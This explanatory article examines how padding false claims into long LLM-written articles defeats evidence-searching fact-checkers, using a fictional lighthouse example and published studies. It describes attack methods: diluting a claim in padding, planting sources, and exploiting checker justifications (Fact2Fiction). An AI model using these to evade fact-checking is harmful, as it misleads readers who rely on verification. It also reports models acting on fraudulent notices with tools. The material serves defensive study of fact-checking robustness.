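# How long generated text can mislead fact-checkers that search for evidence

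## How a fact-checker that searches for evidence works

Automated fact-checking software finds claims (statements that evidence can show to be true or false) and judges them against that evidence. Researchers have worked on it since the early 2010s (*The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models*, 2023). Human fact-checkers need hours or even days to reach a verdict and can rarely keep up with what appears online, according to *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026). Newer checkers rely on large language models for much of their work, but these models also let anyone turn a one-line falsehood into a long, fluent article at almost no cost. Most tests of these checkers use the one-line version. Whether a checker still works on the article, here called an expanded text, depends on what happens to the claim as the system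 processes it.

*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to fool such systems, describes a standard process of four stages: detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and writing a justification. Long texts can mislead a fact-checker at points that this outline groups together, so this section divides the middle of the process more finely and uses five steps: finding the claim, writing a search query, retrieving evidence, condensing it, and giving a verdict with reasons.

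### One short claim

In the fictional town of Tarnwick, the sentence "Tarnwick council painted its lighthouse green in 2019" is false. Suppose only three web pages are at all relevant to it. A council notice reads "Tarnwick council repainted the lighthouse red and white in spring 2019." A tourist guide describes the lighthouse's opening hours, the view and the harbour walk. A local news story reports that "Tarnwick council brought in green bins in 2019."

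Finding the claim is easy here because the claim is the whole input. Real input also contains opinions ("the lighthouse looks lovely") and predictions, which a checker has to set aside. Many systems then split a claim into smaller ones, which is called decomposition. In this example, the smaller claims are that the council painted the lighthouse, that the paint was green, and that this happened in 2019.

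The simplest search query is the claim itself. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 language models using a simple checker that sends the claim to Google unchanged. In *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025), a model plans the queries instead. For a claim about the Tarnwick lighthouse, it might search for "Tarnwick lighthouse colour". Planned queries can find pages that share little of the claim's wording, but the planning step is another point at which a model can misunderstand the claim.

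Retrieval ranks stored passages or web pages by how well they match the query. Keyword search does this by counting shared words and giving rare words more weight. The council notice shares "Tarnwick", "council", "lighthouse" and "2019" with the claim. The story about the bins shares "Tarnwick", "council", "green" and "2019", so on a plain count the two pages tie. But far fewer pages contain "lighthouse" than "green", so the notice ranks higher. BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, also limits how much a repeated word can add to the score and corrects for document length, so that long pages don't rank higher just because they contain more words. Keyword search can miss a relevant page that is worded differently, such as one that says "the old tower got a fresh coat of red", because it shares almost no words with the query.

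Embeddings get round this. An embedding is a list of numbers, usually hundreds or thousands of them, that a model computes to stand for a text's meaning. A toy version needs only two: one for how much a text concerns paintwork, one for how much it concerns visiting the town. Say the claim gets (4, 3), the council notice (1, 0) and the tourist guide (0, 1). Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow from the same starting point and measures the angle between two arrows. To compute it, one multiplies the matching numbers, adds the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

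$$\cos(\text{claim}, \text{notice}) = \frac{4 \times 1 + 3 \times 0}{5 \times 1} = 0.8$$

The same sum for the tourist guide gives 0.6, so the notice ranks first. Arrows that point the same way score 1 and arrows at right angles score 0, whatever their length.

Whatever the ranking method, the system keeps only the first few results, called the "top k", where the designer chooses k. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* mentions one system that keeps ten. The checker that Lin and colleagues built keeps only the title and snippet of the first result. In the Tarnwick case, the council notice ranks first, so a system with k set to 1 keeps it. If the notice had ranked second, that system could have recovered it only by searching again, as ClaimCheck can.

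A model then summarizes the search results that are relevant to the claim. In this case, the summary says that the council repainted the tower red and white in spring 2019. Many systems base their verdict on this summary and don't use the full pages again.

To reach a verdict, the system decides whether the evidence implies the claim (called entailment), contradicts it or does neither. *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* quotes a definition of entailment that covers cases where "the truth of hypothesis h is highly plausible given text t". A diary entry that reads "watched the council's painters turn the lighthouse green, June 2019" would entail the claim. The council notice contradicts it, and the opening hours don't settle it. FEVER, a widely used benchmark of short claims, labels these three cases Supported, Refuted and Not Enough Info. The system correctly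 returns Refuted here, although the council could in principle have painted the tower twice that year. The definition requires high plausibility, and a checker that required proof would refute almost nothing.

### The same claim inside a 500-word article

Now suppose a language model expands the sentence to 500 words, as experimenters have done with false headlines. The result has the headline "A new summer for Tarnwick harbour" and about 25 sentences. It covers the lighthouse's history, the harbour walk, a café owner's hopes for the season and the opening hours, all accurately described. The claim is in the fourteenth sentence: "Visitors who climb the tower, still bright in the green the council chose in 2019, can see as far as the islands." The rest is padding, which means material that does not affect whether the claim is true.

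The false claim, once trivial to find, is now difficult to find. The article contains perhaps a dozen checkable statements, and the false one has moved from a main clause to an aside in a sentence about the view. A checker that looks for one central claim would reasonably choose the revival of the harbour instead. A checker that takes every statement has to run about a dozen searches rather than one.

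The query changes too. If the system writes it from the headline or a summary of the article, "lighthouse" may survive, but "green" and "2019" probably will not. If the system searches with an embedding of the whole article, the visitors' material turns the arrow towards the tourist guide. Suppose the article is (5, 12) in the toy scheme, an arrow of length 13. Its similarity is then 5/13, or 0.38, to the council notice and 12/13, or 0.92, to the tourist guide. The guide now ranks above the notice, even though the article still contains the false claim. This is dilution, where the surrounding text reduces the claim's influence on the query. The numbers are made up to show the mechanism, and real embeddings do not separate topics so neatly.

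With k at 1, the checker no longer has the notice and can only summarize the tourist guide. Even an accurate summary of the guide will only cover details such as opening hours. The checker may also have summarized the article itself before searching. That summary loses the claim if it mentions only the harbour. It can also distort the claim, for example by saying "the council repainted the lighthouse in 2019", which turns a false claim into a true one. Distortion is arguably worse than loss, because the checker will then find good evidence for the wrong sentence.

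When the checker reaches its verdict, the evidence it has found supports the opening hours, the walk and the view, but contains nothing about green paint. If it has to give the whole text one label, Supported is the natural choice, even though no single step has made a gross mistake. Not Enough Info would be a milder failure. To reach Refuted, the checker has to extract the aside from sentence fourteen, specify which tower and council it refers to, and search for evidence on that statement alone.

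A good score on ready-made claims is weak evidence that a system can handle the whole fact-checking process. Lin and colleagues found that models' accuracy in verifying a fixed set of claims differed significantly from their performance on the process from end to end.

### Matching known falsehoods and searching for evidence

Some systems check whether a claim repeats one in a store of claims that human fact-checkers have already judged, instead of looking for evidence. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 199 papers, treats retrieving earlier fact-checks and retrieving evidence as separate tasks.

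The British charity Full Fact runs a matching system at scale. Its *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) explains that the tool converts claims and sentences from the media into vectors (embeddings) and compares their directions. This comparison alone often confused different people or places. For example, the vector for a sentence about a green lighthouse in the next town would point almost the same way as the vector for the Tarnwick claim. The developers added a component that recognises names and another that tags parts of speech, then trained a further model to predict how likely a match is. They never ask a generative model whether a claim is true because, as of February 2025, they believed no model could answer that reliably. The models have improved a good deal since then.

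A fact-checker's design affects how well padding can hide a false claim. Full Fact splits text into single sentences before comparing them, so two dozen true sentences about a harbour cannot dilute the false one. The aside about green paint could still be missed, because most of its sentence concerns the view. Comparison with a store of known falsehoods also cannot catch a claim that nobody has checked before. Searching open sources for evidence on both sides can help with such claims, but some of that evidence may be unreliable because anyone can publish on the open web.

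Designers can also combine the two by looking for an existing fact-check first and searching only when the claim is new, or they can search only a restricted pool of sources. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a chatbot from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, which answers only from about 12,000 sources that the company's journalists have vetted.

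### What an attacker can control and see

How badly a checker can fail depends partly on what the attacker can control and see. Every attacker controls the text being checked. Some also control a few of the sources, because they can publish web pages or edit an open encyclopedia. An attacker may see none of the checker's output, only its verdict, or its verdict with reasons.

| The attacker sees | Controls only the submitted text | Also controls some sources |
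|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Submits one text and hopes that it passes | Publishes pages that repeat the claim before anyone checks it |
| The verdict | Rewords and resubmits until the verdict changes | Adds pages until the verdict changes |
| The reasons | Learns which statement the checker picked out and which evidence counted against it | Writes pages against the exact points on which the verdict rested |

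Expanding a claim into an article belongs in the top left cell. It requires no access and no feedback, so every deployed checker is exposed to it. Fact2Fiction, an attack described by Liu and colleagues, belongs in the bottom right cell. It used the justifications of two recent checkers to create false evidence against their sub-claims, and it succeeded against both. This creates a problem for designers, because the justifications that help an honest reader judge a verdict also help an attacker.

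A "black-box" attacker can only submit inputs and collect outputs, while a "white-box" attacker has the model itself and can inspect its workings. Most of the attacks on claims that the survey covers are black-box. Liu and colleagues want more white-box tests of the verdict step because many capable models are now free to download.

### Fifty-three attacks and thirteen defences

The same survey sorts 53 published attacks by what the attacker changes. Thirty-eight change the claim. One replaces names with general words, so "Tarnwick lighthouse" would become "the lighthouse" and the search would lose its best keyword. Another rewrites claims as casual conversation, which alone cut one search tool's recall (the share of relevant documents it finds) from 90% to 72.2%. Thirteen change the evidence, either by planting false material where the search will find it or by altering genuine material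 so that the search misses it.

The remaining two create new pairs of claim and evidence, and are closer to tests than to attacks. Models trained on FEVER had learned that certain phrases, such as "did not", tend to go with certain verdicts. Researchers wrote new pairs with different facts but the same relation between claim and evidence, so that the phrases no longer predicted the verdict. Accuracy fell by more than 20 points, to below 60%.

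Thirteen of the 53 attacks have a matching defence: ten on claims, two on evidence and one on pairs. That count is generous, since three of the ten attacks on claims are included for a training method that, according to the survey, does not address them directly. Another of the ten, which tests reasoning about dates over several steps, also appears in the survey's list of unsolved problems. Researchers have also focused on attacks with convenient test sets. Eight defences address a single attack on pairs, while 28 attacks on claims have none.

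The larger gap for expanded texts is that none of the 38 attacks on claims turns a claim into an article. Of these attacks, 16 generate a sentence and 22 alter words or characters. The closest attacks add a second statement, an unverifiable statement, or a tautology (a clause that cannot be false). Tautologies are a short form of padding, and they were especially disruptive both to older checkers and to ones that use language models, though the models in that test, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, are much less capable than those of December 2026.

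### Fact-checkers in use in 2026

Vykopal and colleagues note that designers generally intend these systems to support human decisions, and professional fact-checkers use them that way. More than 40 organisations in 30 countries use Full Fact's tools, which process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, and people then do the checking. AI may be starting to do more of the checking itself. In *Manual fact-checking is over* (November 2026), Caulfield described leaving an AI agent to check 82 circulating photos overnight. He rated the results far above what almost any person could do, but still wanted a human to validate them. This is one developer's account of using his own tool on photos, so it is limited evidence about long texts.

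The public is less careful. DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* that millions of people already use chatbots to verify things. They tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had checked, and concluded that even models with reasoning and web search need curated material to be reliable. In August 2026 Full Fact (2026) reported that several chatbots had given it misinformation about false claims in circulation, both before and after it published articles on them, so a correct page on the web does not guarantee a correct answer.

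Arya and colleagues presented RealTiCheck, a fact-checker that searches for evidence, in November 2026. Of the recent tests of such systems with professionals, theirs is the most thorough. RealTiCheck searches the web for news related to a claim, uses language models for narrow tasks, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. According to pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen*, it is meant to free human fact-checkers for claims that need more judgement.

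On benchmark data, RealTiCheck reached a macro-F1 of 0.81. F1 combines precision (the share of claims labelled "supported" that deserve the label) with recall (the share of claims deserving the label that receive it). Macro-F1 averages this score over the possible verdicts, so that a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. Restricting the evidence to mainstream news improved macro-F1 by 5.9%, restricting it to documents relevant to the claim improved it by 14.7%, and applying both filters improved it by 19.1%. Filtering for relevance thus helped more than twice as much as filtering for mainstream sources, which matters when a padded query fills the search results with irrelevant pages.

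The other design choice is how to handle sources that disagree. A majority vote often did worse than a threshold set by the operator. If three of eight articles support a claim, a 25% threshold gives "supported" and a 75% threshold does not. Arya and colleagues tried several thresholds in a six-day trial, in which seven hired professional fact-checkers judged 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old. At 75%, the precision of "supported" verdicts was 0.88. At 25%, the F1 for that verdict was 0.83, and it rose to 0.87 on the claims where the professionals all agreed. Both the professionals and the system started with claims that had already been singled out, so the trial did not test picking claims out of a text, which is the step that the Tarnwick article makes hardest.

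## What happened when false headlines were expanded to 500 words

Aldahoul and Zaki (2025), in *Toward a Safer Web*, ran the most direct experiment on expanded texts. They took headlines that human fact-checkers had already judged, had a language model expand each one to about 500 words, and submitted the results to a system that looks for known falsehoods. It caught 99.3% of the false ones, but the test was easier than it sounds because the system had the original headlines on file.

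### From headline to article

Aldahoul and Zaki collected 20,950 headlines that PolitiFact or Snopes, another American fact-checking site, had rated false, and 4,000 that the sites had rated true or mostly true. They counted headlines that Snopes rated "Unproven" or "Unfounded" as false. They then drew 5,000 false and 2,000 true headlines at random, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote a 500-word discussion of each. They also turned the headlines into multiple-choice questions and into passages of a few lines, which they translated into five languages. Only the 500-word discussions come close to the length of an article.

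One of Aldahoul and Zaki's examples expands the false headline "Australia is the first country to begin microchipping its citizens". The expanded text quotes the headline in its first sentence, treats the programme as real, and goes on to discuss identity theft, consent, surveillance, hacking and health risks. Aldahoul and Zaki expected GPT-4o-mini to invent facts, and they saw this as helping the attack because such facts can make a false headline more convincing.

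Nearly all of this text is about microchips, whereas the Tarnwick article mentioned its false claim only in an aside. The experiment therefore tests the effect of length, but it hardly tests the effect of diluting a false claim with text about other subjects.

### Which part of the system decides

The system is a browser plug-in that uses five agents to warn people about false text on a page. A crawler extracts text from news sites, comments and reviews and cuts it into chunks. A manager passes the chunks on and notifies the user. An optional topic agent assigns each chunk to one or more of ten subjects, such as health or crime, so that the system searches only part of its store. A detection agent decides whether the text is false. A judge agent checks that every chunk reached the detection agent and that the manager's message matched the detection agent's answer. It does not check whether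 that answer is right, so it will approve a wrong answer that the manager passes on correctly.

The detection agent relies only on a store of 5,000 false headlines. It computes an embedding of the incoming text and finds the stored headline with the highest cosine similarity. It then uses Llama 3.1 8B, a small, freely available model that Meta released in 2024, to check whether the text and headline match. The agent labels the text false if they match and factual otherwise, so "factual" means only that the text did not match the nearest known falsehood. This is the same basic approach as Full Fact's matching tool, except that the agent uses a general-purpose language model to decide what counts as a match.

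The accuracy figures describe this detection step. Aldahoul and Zaki tested the topic agent separately, and its list of subjects included the right one for 91.18% of the expanded texts. For about one text in eleven, a search narrowed by subject would have skipped the relevant headline. Narrowing made the search about three times faster on average, but with only 5,000 headlines to search, the added speed doesn't seem worth the missed headlines.

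### Repeating a falsehood and failing to detect it

Before testing the full system, Aldahoul and Zaki gave the expanded texts to Llama 3.1 8B alone and asked for a summary of a few lines. They expected a safe model to refuse and to warn the user about misinformation, and they used GPT-4o to judge whether Llama had done so. Their attack success rate is the share of false texts for which Llama simply did the task. The rate was 100% for summaries and for translations from French, and 97.72% for multiple-choice questions.

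These figures measure how often Llama repeated a falsehood when given a task, not how often it would have recognised the falsehood if asked. Aldahoul and Zaki tested recognition by asking Llama whether each short headline contained misinformation. It correctly said yes to 53.26% of the false headlines and no to 68.6% of the true ones. The researchers call this close to random guessing, which is a little harsh because the two figures average 61% and guessing would average 50%. Llama had some weak ability to tell the headlines apart, but showed none of it when asked to summarise. The length of the text also changed with the task, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

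Other experiments separate the two abilities better. In *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the same Llama model rated the credibility of news items and of claims that fact-checkers had found false, on a scale of one to seven. Credible news averaged 5.74 and the false claims 3.56, so the model could distinguish them to some extent. The model then received short false notices that asked for things like payments or passwords, along with simulated tools for carrying out the requests. It carried out the requests in 63% of the notices it had just rated three or lower.

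Both models acted on fewer false notices when they had to rate them first. Llama acted on 75% of all the false notices with the rating and 98% without it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a much newer model, acted on 29% and 48% respectively. The notices were short and the failure was an action, so these percentages don't apply to summaries of articles. But they suggest that a model's willingness to do a task is poor evidence of whether it would call the text true.

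*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) reports a similar effect, in which models are less likely to correct a factual error when it is part of an everyday request. According to *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025), models reinforce false premises more often when they are unsure of the facts, and Llama 3.1 was especially prone to this. Current chatbots probably fail less than 100% of the time. In January 2026, the 11 chatbots in NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) repeated false claims a little more than 28% of the time, although that audit used ten claims from the news and no long articles.

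It is also debatable whether summarising a false article without a warning is a failure. Someone who asks for a summary usually wants to know what the article says. A summary that begins "the article claims that Australia..." attributes the claim to the article, but it counts as a successful attack here because Llama didn't refuse. A fact-checker that condenses a text before searching also needs the summary to keep the false claim. The summary becomes dangerous when it reaches a reader without being checked.

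### Results with the store of known falsehoods

The results are very different with retrieval. The table gives the results for short headlines, and for the 500-word texts using three embedding models. The last two columns convert the percentages into approximate counts. A false alarm is a true text that the system marked as false.

| Input | Embedding model | False texts caught | True texts passed | Missed, of 5,000 | False alarms, of 2,000 |
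|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short headline | text-embedding-3-large | 99.76% | 85.25% | 12 | 295 |
| 500 words | text-embedding-3-large | 99.3% | 95.15% | 35 | 97 |
| 500 words | jina-embeddings-v3 | 99.38% | 78.78% | 31 | 424 |
| 500 words | multilingual-e5-large | 99.44% | 78.6% | 28 | 428 |

With the first embedding model, the long texts produced more misses than the short headlines but only a third as many false alarms. Aldahoul and Zaki wrote two prompts for the matching step and reported whichever did better on each kind of input. The reported results use one prompt for the short headlines and the other for the long texts, so the drop in false alarms could come from the length, the prompt or both.

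Their explanation is that a longer text gives the model more context, which makes it easier to distinguish a true text from an unrelated stored falsehood. On-topic expansion can also help a search by adding words related to the claim. But the results for the other two embedding models don't fit this explanation. With each, the 500-word texts had the lowest accuracy on true content of any format compared, about 79%, while the multiple-choice questions and translations ranged from 87% to 97%. If extra context were enough to prevent false matches, it should have helped there too.

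All three runs used the same texts, and Llama made the final decision in each, so the obvious difference is which headline the search gave it. The second and third embedding models may have tended to return headlines closer in subject to the true articles, and Llama may have accepted too many of them, but Aldahoul and Zaki did not test this. The choice of embedding model more than quadrupled the false alarms but barely changed the share of falsehoods caught, so a test with only false texts would have missed the problem.

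### What the 99.3% measures

The store contained the headline for every false text in the experiment, so the system was never tested on a new falsehood. This is a large omission. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) points out that datasets for this kind of matching contain only claims that have already been checked, and leave out the vast majority of unverified claims in circulation.

The system could flag such claims only by accident. Suppose that only half of the false articles it receives repeat a stored headline, and that it flags the other half 4.85% of the time, the same rate at which it flagged true texts. It would then catch about 52% of the false articles, down from 99.3%. Aldahoul and Zaki acknowledge part of this problem, warning that such a system becomes ineffective if nobody updates the store.

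Even for stored falsehoods, the matching was probably easier than it would be in practice. The opening sentence of the Australian example repeats the stored headline word for word, so a simple keyword search might well have found it. An article that mentioned the same claim in a subordinate clause about airport queues would be harder to match.

The model was also used only to check whether a text matched a headline, not whether either was true. Human fact-checkers had already rated the headlines false. There are good reasons to build a checker this way, as Full Fact's caution about generative models suggests. But the result doesn't show whether a fact-checker that searches for fresh evidence would find any from a 500-word text. And if a headline in the store had been wrongly rated false, the system would flag accurate articles that matched it.

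Choosing the better prompt after seeing the results is a smaller concern, because with only two candidates, luck alone can't have inflated the scores by much. But a deployed plug-in would have to choose a prompt before knowing what kind of text was coming, and the scores for the lower-scoring prompt are unpublished.

The attack was also very simple. GPT-4o-mini expanded each headline using one fixed instruction, and nobody revised the texts that the system caught. Aldahoul and Zaki describe a setting in which the attacker sees whether the system judged a text true or false, but their attacker did not use these verdicts. A harder test would let the attacker try again and would keep some of the false headlines out of the store.

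### True articles and debunkings on the same subject

The 2,000 true headlines were a random sample, not paired with falsehoods on the same subject. Many were presumably about unrelated subjects, and for those the system only had to distinguish, for example, a text about school budgets from a false claim about microchips. Even so, it raised false alarms on 5% to 21% of the expanded versions.

A true article on the same subject would be harder to judge. Suppose the store contains "Tarnwick council painted its lighthouse green in 2019" and the plug-in reads an accurate article about how the council painted it red and white that year. The search will almost certainly return the stored headline, and the result then depends on whether Llama takes the colour into account. The first criterion in both prompts is whether the text "discusses the same topic as any of the false news headlines", and the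 article meets it. The prompts also require the same or similar content and meaning, which the article does not have. It is unclear how an eight-billion-parameter model would resolve this.

Debunkings are even harder, because they often quote the falsehood in full. *When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) distinguishes four ways an article can treat a false claim: leave it out, adopt it, quote and reject it, or attribute it to someone without judging whether it is true. A checker that looks for matching content can easily treat the last three alike. In the worst case, the plug-in would put a warning on the Snopes article that supplied the headline.

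The best evidence on how often models mistake corrections for misinformation comes from short social media posts. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on replies that people had written to correct misinformation. GPT-4 misclassified 10.21% of the replies as misinformation, two versions of GPT-3.5 misclassified 22.11% and 26.12%, and an older classifier trained to detect fake news misclassified 97.93%.

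All of these models are well behind those of December 2026, so a newer one would probably make fewer such mistakes. But Gligorić and colleagues asked their models directly about misinformation, which at least prompts them to consider whether the writer agrees with the claim. Asking whether two texts match is less likely to prompt this, so I expect the plug-in to handle debunkings worse.

Better instructions do help. Gligorić and colleagues reduced errors significantly with prompts that explained the difference between using a phrase and mentioning it. The plug-in could also offer Llama a third answer for texts that mention the headline but reject it.

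### How many of the warnings would be right

How often a checker's warnings are right depends on both its accuracy and the share of incoming articles that are false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 articles are false, and all 50 repeat headlines in the store. With the best embedding model, the system flags 99.3% of the false articles (about 50) and 4.85% of the 950 true ones (about 46), so nearly half of its warnings are wrong. With multilingual-e5-large, which caught 99.44% of false texts and passed 78.6% of true ones, the system gives about 50 correct warnings and about 203 false alarms, so about four in five warnings are wrong.

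*Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the general formula, in a discussion of software that detects AI-generated images:

$$\text{share of warnings that are right} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Here π is the base rate, the share of incoming articles that are false. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of false articles that the system flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of true articles that it flags. In the example, π is 0.05, TPR is 0.993 and FPR is 0.0485, which gives 0.52.

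Nobody knows the base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting this share across a plausible range. One measurement comes from Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), which sampled posts on five subjects, including health and migration, in four European countries in October 2025. The sampling gave widely viewed posts more weight, and professional fact-checkers judged the sampled posts. About 1% of the LinkedIn posts contained false or misleading information, compared with 11% on X and 25% on TikTok.

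The share of false claims is higher still when people choose what to check. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) studied posts on X that users had asked the chatbot Grok to verify. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true. If its verdicts were right, about 49% were false.

| Where the texts come from | Share that is false | Warnings that are right, text-embedding-3-large | Warnings that are right, multilingual-e5-large |
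|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn posts | 1% | 17% | 4% |
| The example above | 5% | 52% | 20% |
| X posts | 11% | 72% | 36% |
| TikTok posts | 25% | 87% | 61% |
| X posts that users asked Grok about | 49% | 95% | 81% |
| Aldahoul and Zaki's test set | 71% | 98% | 92% |

These figures are rough because they apply error rates from 500-word texts to base rates from social media posts. They are also too favorable, because they are calculated as if every falsehood were already in the store and no true article were a debunking. Even so, the last row shows how much better the results look on the test set. Archives of fact-checks can't supply a realistic base rate either, since professional fact-checkers mostly write about falsehoods. Wack and Warren cite figures of 11% for PolitiFact and 29% for Snopes as the share of articles with a true or mostly true verdict.

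Whether a given share of correct warnings is good enough depends on how the warnings are used. Readers would soon stop trusting a plug-in that showed them warnings directly if four in five were wrong. But the same system could save human fact-checkers a lot of work. They would read about 253 of the 1,000 articles in the example and miss almost none of the falsehoods already on file.

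## Finding the claim to check in a long text

The plug-in that Aldahoul and Zaki tested compared incoming text with a list of known falsehoods, so it didn't have to pick a claim out of an article. A checker that searches for evidence must first determine what to search for. It can check the whole text at once, pick one central claim, or extract every checkable statement.

Checking the whole text at once takes one search and one verdict, and it avoids a rewriting step that could distort the claim. This works for a single sentence, but a 500-word article makes the search query less focused and contains too many claims for one verdict.

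Picking out the central claim takes one extra model call and gives the search a short, clean query. But the rest of the text goes unchecked, so a writer can hide a false claim from the fact-checker by making the article mainly about something else.

Only the third option is designed to check an aside like the one about green paint in the Tarnwick article. It needs a search for every statement and a rule for combining the verdicts, and it gives the model many more chances to make a mistake.

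### One central claim: CheckThat! 2025

Claim normalisation means rewriting a noisy post as a short, clear statement of its central claim. *From Chaos to Clarity* (2023) introduced the task, and CheckThat!, a series of fact-checking competitions, adopted it in 2025. Eighteen teams took part, across 20 languages (Sundriyal, Chakraborty and Nakov, 2025, *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 2 on Claim Normalization*). The reference answers came from human fact-checkers.

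The input posts were short. In English they averaged about 94 words, and the reference claims about 14, according to *DS@GT at CheckThat! 2025* (Pramov, Ma and Patel, 2025). Many posts contained the same text three times, probably because of a data error, so their real content was even shorter.

The organisers scored systems with METEOR, which *AKCIT-FN at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) describes as aligning a system's words with the reference by exact matches, word stems and synonyms. A perfect match scores close to 1. These are some of the English results:

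| Approach | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Generate claims in several ways and keep the one closest to their average embedding (first place) | 0.457 |
| Reuse the claim from a similar training post, or ask GPT-4o-mini if there is none (second place) | 0.452 |
| Train a 14-billion-parameter model to ask who, what, where, when, why and how (third place) | 0.411 |
| Organisers' baseline, a smaller trained model | 0.287 |
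| Copy the first 100 characters of the post | 0.23 |

The last row comes from *UNH at CheckThat! 2025* (Wilder, Kadapala and colleagues, 2025). Copying the start of the post would have beaten two of the 17 teams that entered in English.

The second-placed system, built by Pramov and colleagues, worked because many test posts had near-duplicates in the training data. A new article written to mislead would have no such match. The third-placed team, Sharma, Suneesh and colleagues (2025), measured the effect of each part of its method in *TIFIN at CheckThat! 2025*. The six questions raised METEOR from 0.291 to 0.341, and showing the model similar solved examples raised it to 0.412.

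Some of the low scores came from posts whose text didn't contain the reference claim. One post only urged people to share a video and quoted a religious verse, while its reference claim was about Spanish radio broadcasting Sanskrit verses during the pandemic. The fact-checker had presumably seen the video, but no system could recover the claim from the text alone.

METEOR is also a poor measure of whether the output preserves the claim. Changing "red" to "green" in "Tarnwick council painted its lighthouse red in 2019" leaves seven of the eight words the same. *From Chaos to Clarity* found that an output could also score well on BERTScore, which compares embeddings instead of words, and still get the facts wrong.

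Wilder and colleagues give an example of how this affects a system trained to score well. One post gave a US senator's salary, pointed to Joe Biden's house and added "seems legit". Their best-scoring model extracted "Joe Biden owns the house in this photo", which misses the insinuation. Lower-scoring methods captured the insinuation, although one output also added mortgage payments and insurance premiums that the post never mentioned.

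Length alone did not lead to poor results. Spanish posts averaged 227 words by Sharma and colleagues' count, and the best Spanish score was 0.608, well above the best English score. But every post was in the dataset because a fact-checker had already picked out a claim in it. Under the task's rules, a system that returned the claim about the harbour's revival from the Tarnwick article would be correct.

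### Extracting every statement

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a method that works through a text sentence by sentence. A language model first selects the sentences that contain something checkable and cuts out the rest, such as opinions. It then resolves ambiguity, for example by working out from nearby sentences what "they" or "next year" refers to. Finally, it splits each sentence into standalone statements and puts any inferred context in square brackets.

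The following paragraph makes each of these steps difficult:

> Families come to Tarnwick for the harbour walk and the ice cream. One heritage expert says the tower has looked its best since the council repainted it in 2019. She adds that this shade of green suits the harbour better than any other could.

The false claim is still that Tarnwick council painted its lighthouse green in 2019, but it is split across two sentences. The first mentions the council and the date in a subordinate clause, and the second gives the colour. The main clause of each sentence is an opinion, so a model that judges sentences by their main clauses will discard both. A more careful model will keep the details that the council repainted the tower in 2019 and that the new paint is green.

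The model then has to match "the tower" to the Tarnwick lighthouse, the "coat" to paint, and "that shade of green" to the colour of the 2019 paint. The last match requires both sentences together. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) give their model two sentences of context on either side. A writer could get around this by putting a few lines about ice cream between the two halves of the claim, though human readers might then miss the connection too.

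| Extraction | Statement | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | A heritage expert thinks the tower looks its best. | None (opinion) |
| Poor | The council gave the tower a new coat in 2019. | Supported |
| Good | Tarnwick council repainted the Tarnwick lighthouse in 2019. | Supported |
| Good | Tarnwick council painted the Tarnwick lighthouse green in 2019 [source: unnamed heritage expert]. | Refuted |

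Both statements in the poor extraction are faithful to the paragraph. The falsehood has simply disappeared.

"A heritage expert says the council painted the tower green" is almost impossible to refute, because nobody can find the unnamed expert. The checker needs to test whether the council painted the tower green, and keep the attribution as a note. Magomere and colleagues add a step before splitting the text to identify relations such as attribution, cause and negation, which should help a model separate a claim from its attribution.

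Claimify also discards a whole sentence if it can't resolve every ambiguity in it, even when other parts are checkable. This caution is reasonable for honest text, but a hostile writer can use one vague phrase to keep a whole sentence from being checked. A checker should therefore at least show its user which sentences it skipped.

### Measuring the quality of extraction

Metropolitansky and Larson judge extracted claims in three ways, including entailment and coverage. A claim passes entailment if it must be true whenever the source text is true. Claims have good coverage if they include all the checkable details and leave out the uncheckable ones. For example, if the source sentence is "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", a claim about "numerous stars and stripes" has poor coverage because it omits both numbers.

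The third question is whether a claim can stand alone. Readers often disagree about this, so the researchers test whether adding context changes the verdict. They write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence on both versions and compare the results. For example, a podcast guest named John Smith may support government regulation of electric vehicles. If the claim is shortened to "John Smith supports government regulations", a search might find that he opposes regulating AI, and the checker would wrongly reject the claim.

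They compared four extraction methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024, throughout.

| Method | Claims that the source entails | Checkable details covered | Uncheckable details left out | Claims tested for entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 12,406 |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 7,420 |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 22,786 |
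| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% | 27,717 |

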